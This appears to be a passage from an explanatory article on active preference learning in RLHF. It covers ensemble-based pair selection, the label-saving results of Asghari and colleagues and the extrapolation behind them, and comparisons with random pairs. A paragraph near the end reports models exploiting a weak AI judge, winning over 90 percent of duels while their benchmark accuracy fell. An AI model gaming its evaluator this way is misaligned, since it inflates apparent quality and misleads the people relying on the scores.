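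Sixteen responses form 120 possible pairs. For each pair, every head in the ensemble predicts the probability that the first response wins, and the learner chooses the pair whose predictions have the largest variance. If half the heads predict 0.9 and the other half 0.1, the variance is 0.16. If all of them predict 0.5, it is zero. The rule can therefore distinguish a lack of data from a genuine tie, which the language-model version of Ji and colleagues' active queries can't do.

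In one example, the task is to classify a comment about drinking water as positive or negative. The least informative pair of responses is "Positive." and "Positive sentiment.", and the most informative is "positive" and "Neutral." Choosing pairs at random would waste some labels on responses that differ only in wording.

### What the gain consists of

Asghari and colleagues measured each model's win rate against the starting model on 1,000 new prompts. Information-directed exploration with fewer than 20,000 labels matched the win rate of offline RLHF with 200,000 labels.

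This factor combines the gain from learning online with the gain from choosing informative pairs. Asghari and colleagues call both gains enormous, but they separate them only as curves in a plot and do not give a factor for each. The comparison between online RLHF and information-directed exploration comes closest to isolating the effect of choosing informative pairs, because both train the language model in the same way. Their reward models differ slightly, but the larger head did not help the other algorithms. The comparison between offline and online RLHF isolates the effect of learning online less well, because the online version also has the nudge and trains on pairs with large differences in estimated reward.

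The paper's best-known number, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, is an extrapolation. Asghari and colleagues fitted the curve

w(n) = 1 − ½ · (n/a)^(−b)

to the win rates of each algorithm, where n is the number of labels and a and b are constants. According to these curves, exploration with a million labels would match offline RLHF with a billion.

The forecast's million labels for exploration is only five times the largest number used in the experiments, but its billion for offline RLHF is 5,000 times that number. The forecast also depends on the ratio of the two exponents b. Going from 20,000 to a million labels multiplies the data for exploration by 50, while offline RLHF would have to multiply its own data by 5,000 for the same improvement. This requires b to be about 2.2 times as large for exploration as for offline RLHF. If the ratio were 1.8, offline RLHF would need about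 230 times as many labels to match exploration at a million labels, instead of 1,000 times as many.

The formula also assumes that the win rate approaches 100 percent, which many prompts may not allow. If the starting model already gives the best possible answer to 10 percent of prompts, a new model can win at most half of the duels on those prompts, so its overall win rate cannot exceed 95 percent. In the earlier experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, every win-rate curve appeared to level off, which they attributed to the reward model's limited capacity.

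### From theory to practice

Each device in these experiments stands in for a quantity in the theory, but none matches it exactly.

| Practical device | Theoretical quantity | Main difference |
|---|---|---|
| Ensemble of 10 to 100 reward networks | confidence set, or the learner's beliefs about the reward | the true reward may lie outside the ensemble's range |
| Variance of the predicted outcome | squared uncertainty zᵀV⁻¹z | also depends on the slope of the link |
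| Random choice of one network | draw from the learner's beliefs | only as many possible draws as networks |
| Coin-flip network | 1/N for an option seen N times | counts responses, not differences between them |
| 16 to 100 sampled responses | all possible responses | misses responses the model rarely writes |
| Moving average of recent models | reference model in the KL penalty | moves along with the policy |
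| Win rate against the starting model | preference regret | does not show how far the policy is from the best one |

The slope of the logistic link matters because infomax measures uncertainty about the outcome instead of the reward. The slope is 0.25 when two responses have equal estimated rewards and 0.045 when the rewards differ by 3, so in the second case the same small uncertainty about the reward difference has less than a fifth of the effect on the predicted probability. Infomax therefore tends to avoid duels with a near-certain winner, but it may still compare two poor responses. This is probably less harmful when the language model is also learning, because it writes fewer poor responses as training continues.

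Sampling a short list is a more serious departure from the theory. In the earlier example where online DPO fails, the reference model gives the good response once in 270,000 attempts. With 16 attempts per prompt, it would appear about once in 17,000 prompts. Asghari and colleagues also let the model choose only among the five most likely tokens at each step, so a response that needs a less likely token can never appear. Their algorithm chooses well among the responses it has, but it does not deliberately produce unusual ones, which the bonuses in XPO and COPO are meant to encourage.

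### When informative pairs do not help

Other experiments found that random pairs were better. In *ActiveUltraFeedback*, Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026) collected responses from 30 open-weight models to about 60,000 prompts and had a language model judge them. They used several rules to choose one pair per prompt. On each resulting dataset, they trained an 8-billion-parameter language model with DPO and, separately, a reward model. The table gives the improvement over the starting model in percentage points, averaged over four benchmarks for the language model.

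| Choice of pair | Language model | Reward model |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| Infomax | 1.6 | 29.7 |
| Double Thompson sampling | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| Largest plausible difference in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| Small model against large model, no labels (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

Double Thompson sampling found good responses, as the theory predicts, but paired them with other good responses. Melikidze and colleagues argue that DPO learns little from such pairs, which agrees with the explanation for SEA's results. DeltaUCB is designed to pair a strong response with a weak one. The language model did better when trained on 5,000 to 10,000 of DeltaUCB's pairs than on 60,000 random pairs.

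Labels for such one-sided duels provide little information, and DeltaQwen doesn't collect them. It pairs a response from a 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model with one from a 32-billion-parameter model and assumes that the larger model's response is better. Its success shows that a pair can be useful for DPO even when a label would add almost no information. But for training a reward model, its data were far worse than random pairs.

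Asghari and colleagues' algorithm may work because it uses different pairs for the reward model and the language model. It collects labels on uncertain pairs, which are useful for the reward model, and trains the language model mostly on pairs with a large difference in estimated reward. Melikidze and colleagues' results only weakly support the idea that uncertain pairs are useful for the reward model. Infomax's advantage over random pairs for reward models was 1.9 points, just below the 2 points they consider significant.

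Two other papers report clearer benefits when the goal is to fit a reward model. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) finds that a simple uncertainty rule consistently improved accuracy and best-of-N selection on real preference datasets. *Maximizing the efficiency of human feedback in AI alignment* (2025) also reports gains over random sampling when labels are limited.

A large difference in estimated reward is not always enough either. *Random Is Hard to Beat* (Oh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) tested APL in online DPO with models of up to 7 billion parameters. APL selects the prompts for which the model's responses vary most and then the pairs with the largest difference in implied reward. It gave no consistent improvement over random pairs and took about 20 times as long per update. All the responses came from the model being trained, so they probably differed less in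 quality than responses from 30 different models. In a few runs with random pairs, the weakest model lost much of its general ability, and APL prevented some of these collapses.

### The limits of simulated annotators

In all the experiments that trained a language model, another model supplied the labels, so researchers can repeat a run with the same annotator and change only the algorithm. The simulated annotators are not perfectly predictable. In the experiments of Dwaracherla and colleagues, the simulator agreed with human labels on about 75 percent of test pairs. When it labeled the same pair twice, the labels matched only 62 percent of the time, as expected if the better response won about 74 percent of duels. They compare this to asking a different person each time.

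Experiments that simulate annotators with a Bradley–Terry model exclude two of the main problems that the theory identifies. The simulator can't produce preference cycles, and the learner never has the wrong link function because it fits its rewards with the one the simulator uses. Real annotators also differ in reliability. The survey by Liu and colleagues on the statistics of RLHF describes methods that choose the annotator together with the comparison, because the value of a label depends on who gives it.

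Another problem is that the simulator that trains the model often also judges the result, which can be misleading. In experiments by Oh and colleagues with a small, weak judge, models often won more than 90 percent of duels against their starting version, while their average accuracy on standard benchmarks fell by more than 10 points. Stronger judges led to smaller drops in accuracy.

Asghari and colleagues used a much stronger simulator, which should be harder to exploit, and tested on new prompts. Apart from a few sample responses, they report only win rates judged by the simulator, and testing on new prompts doesn't show whether a model has learned the simulator's mistakes. An algorithm that needs fewer labels to learn the simulator's preferences may also need fewer to learn its mistakes. They also deliberately leave out details needed to reproduce the results.

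Asghari and colleagues used prompts that require a single response. In a longer conversation, a response can be valuable because of what it leads the user to say next, which brings back the problem of credit assignment. They leave such conversations, and agents whose actions have delayed effects, to future work. They also suggest letting an AI system help people compare complex responses.

Annotators could also give more than one bit per response. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) uses an expert's written comments to improve a reward model during training. Fine-tuning the reward model on these comments produced all or nearly all of the improvement from direct expert supervision, with up to 20 times less expert data. Putting the comments in the reward model's prompt required up to 50 times less expert data but produced only about a third of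 the improvement. The study covered two tasks, and the expert was again a language model.
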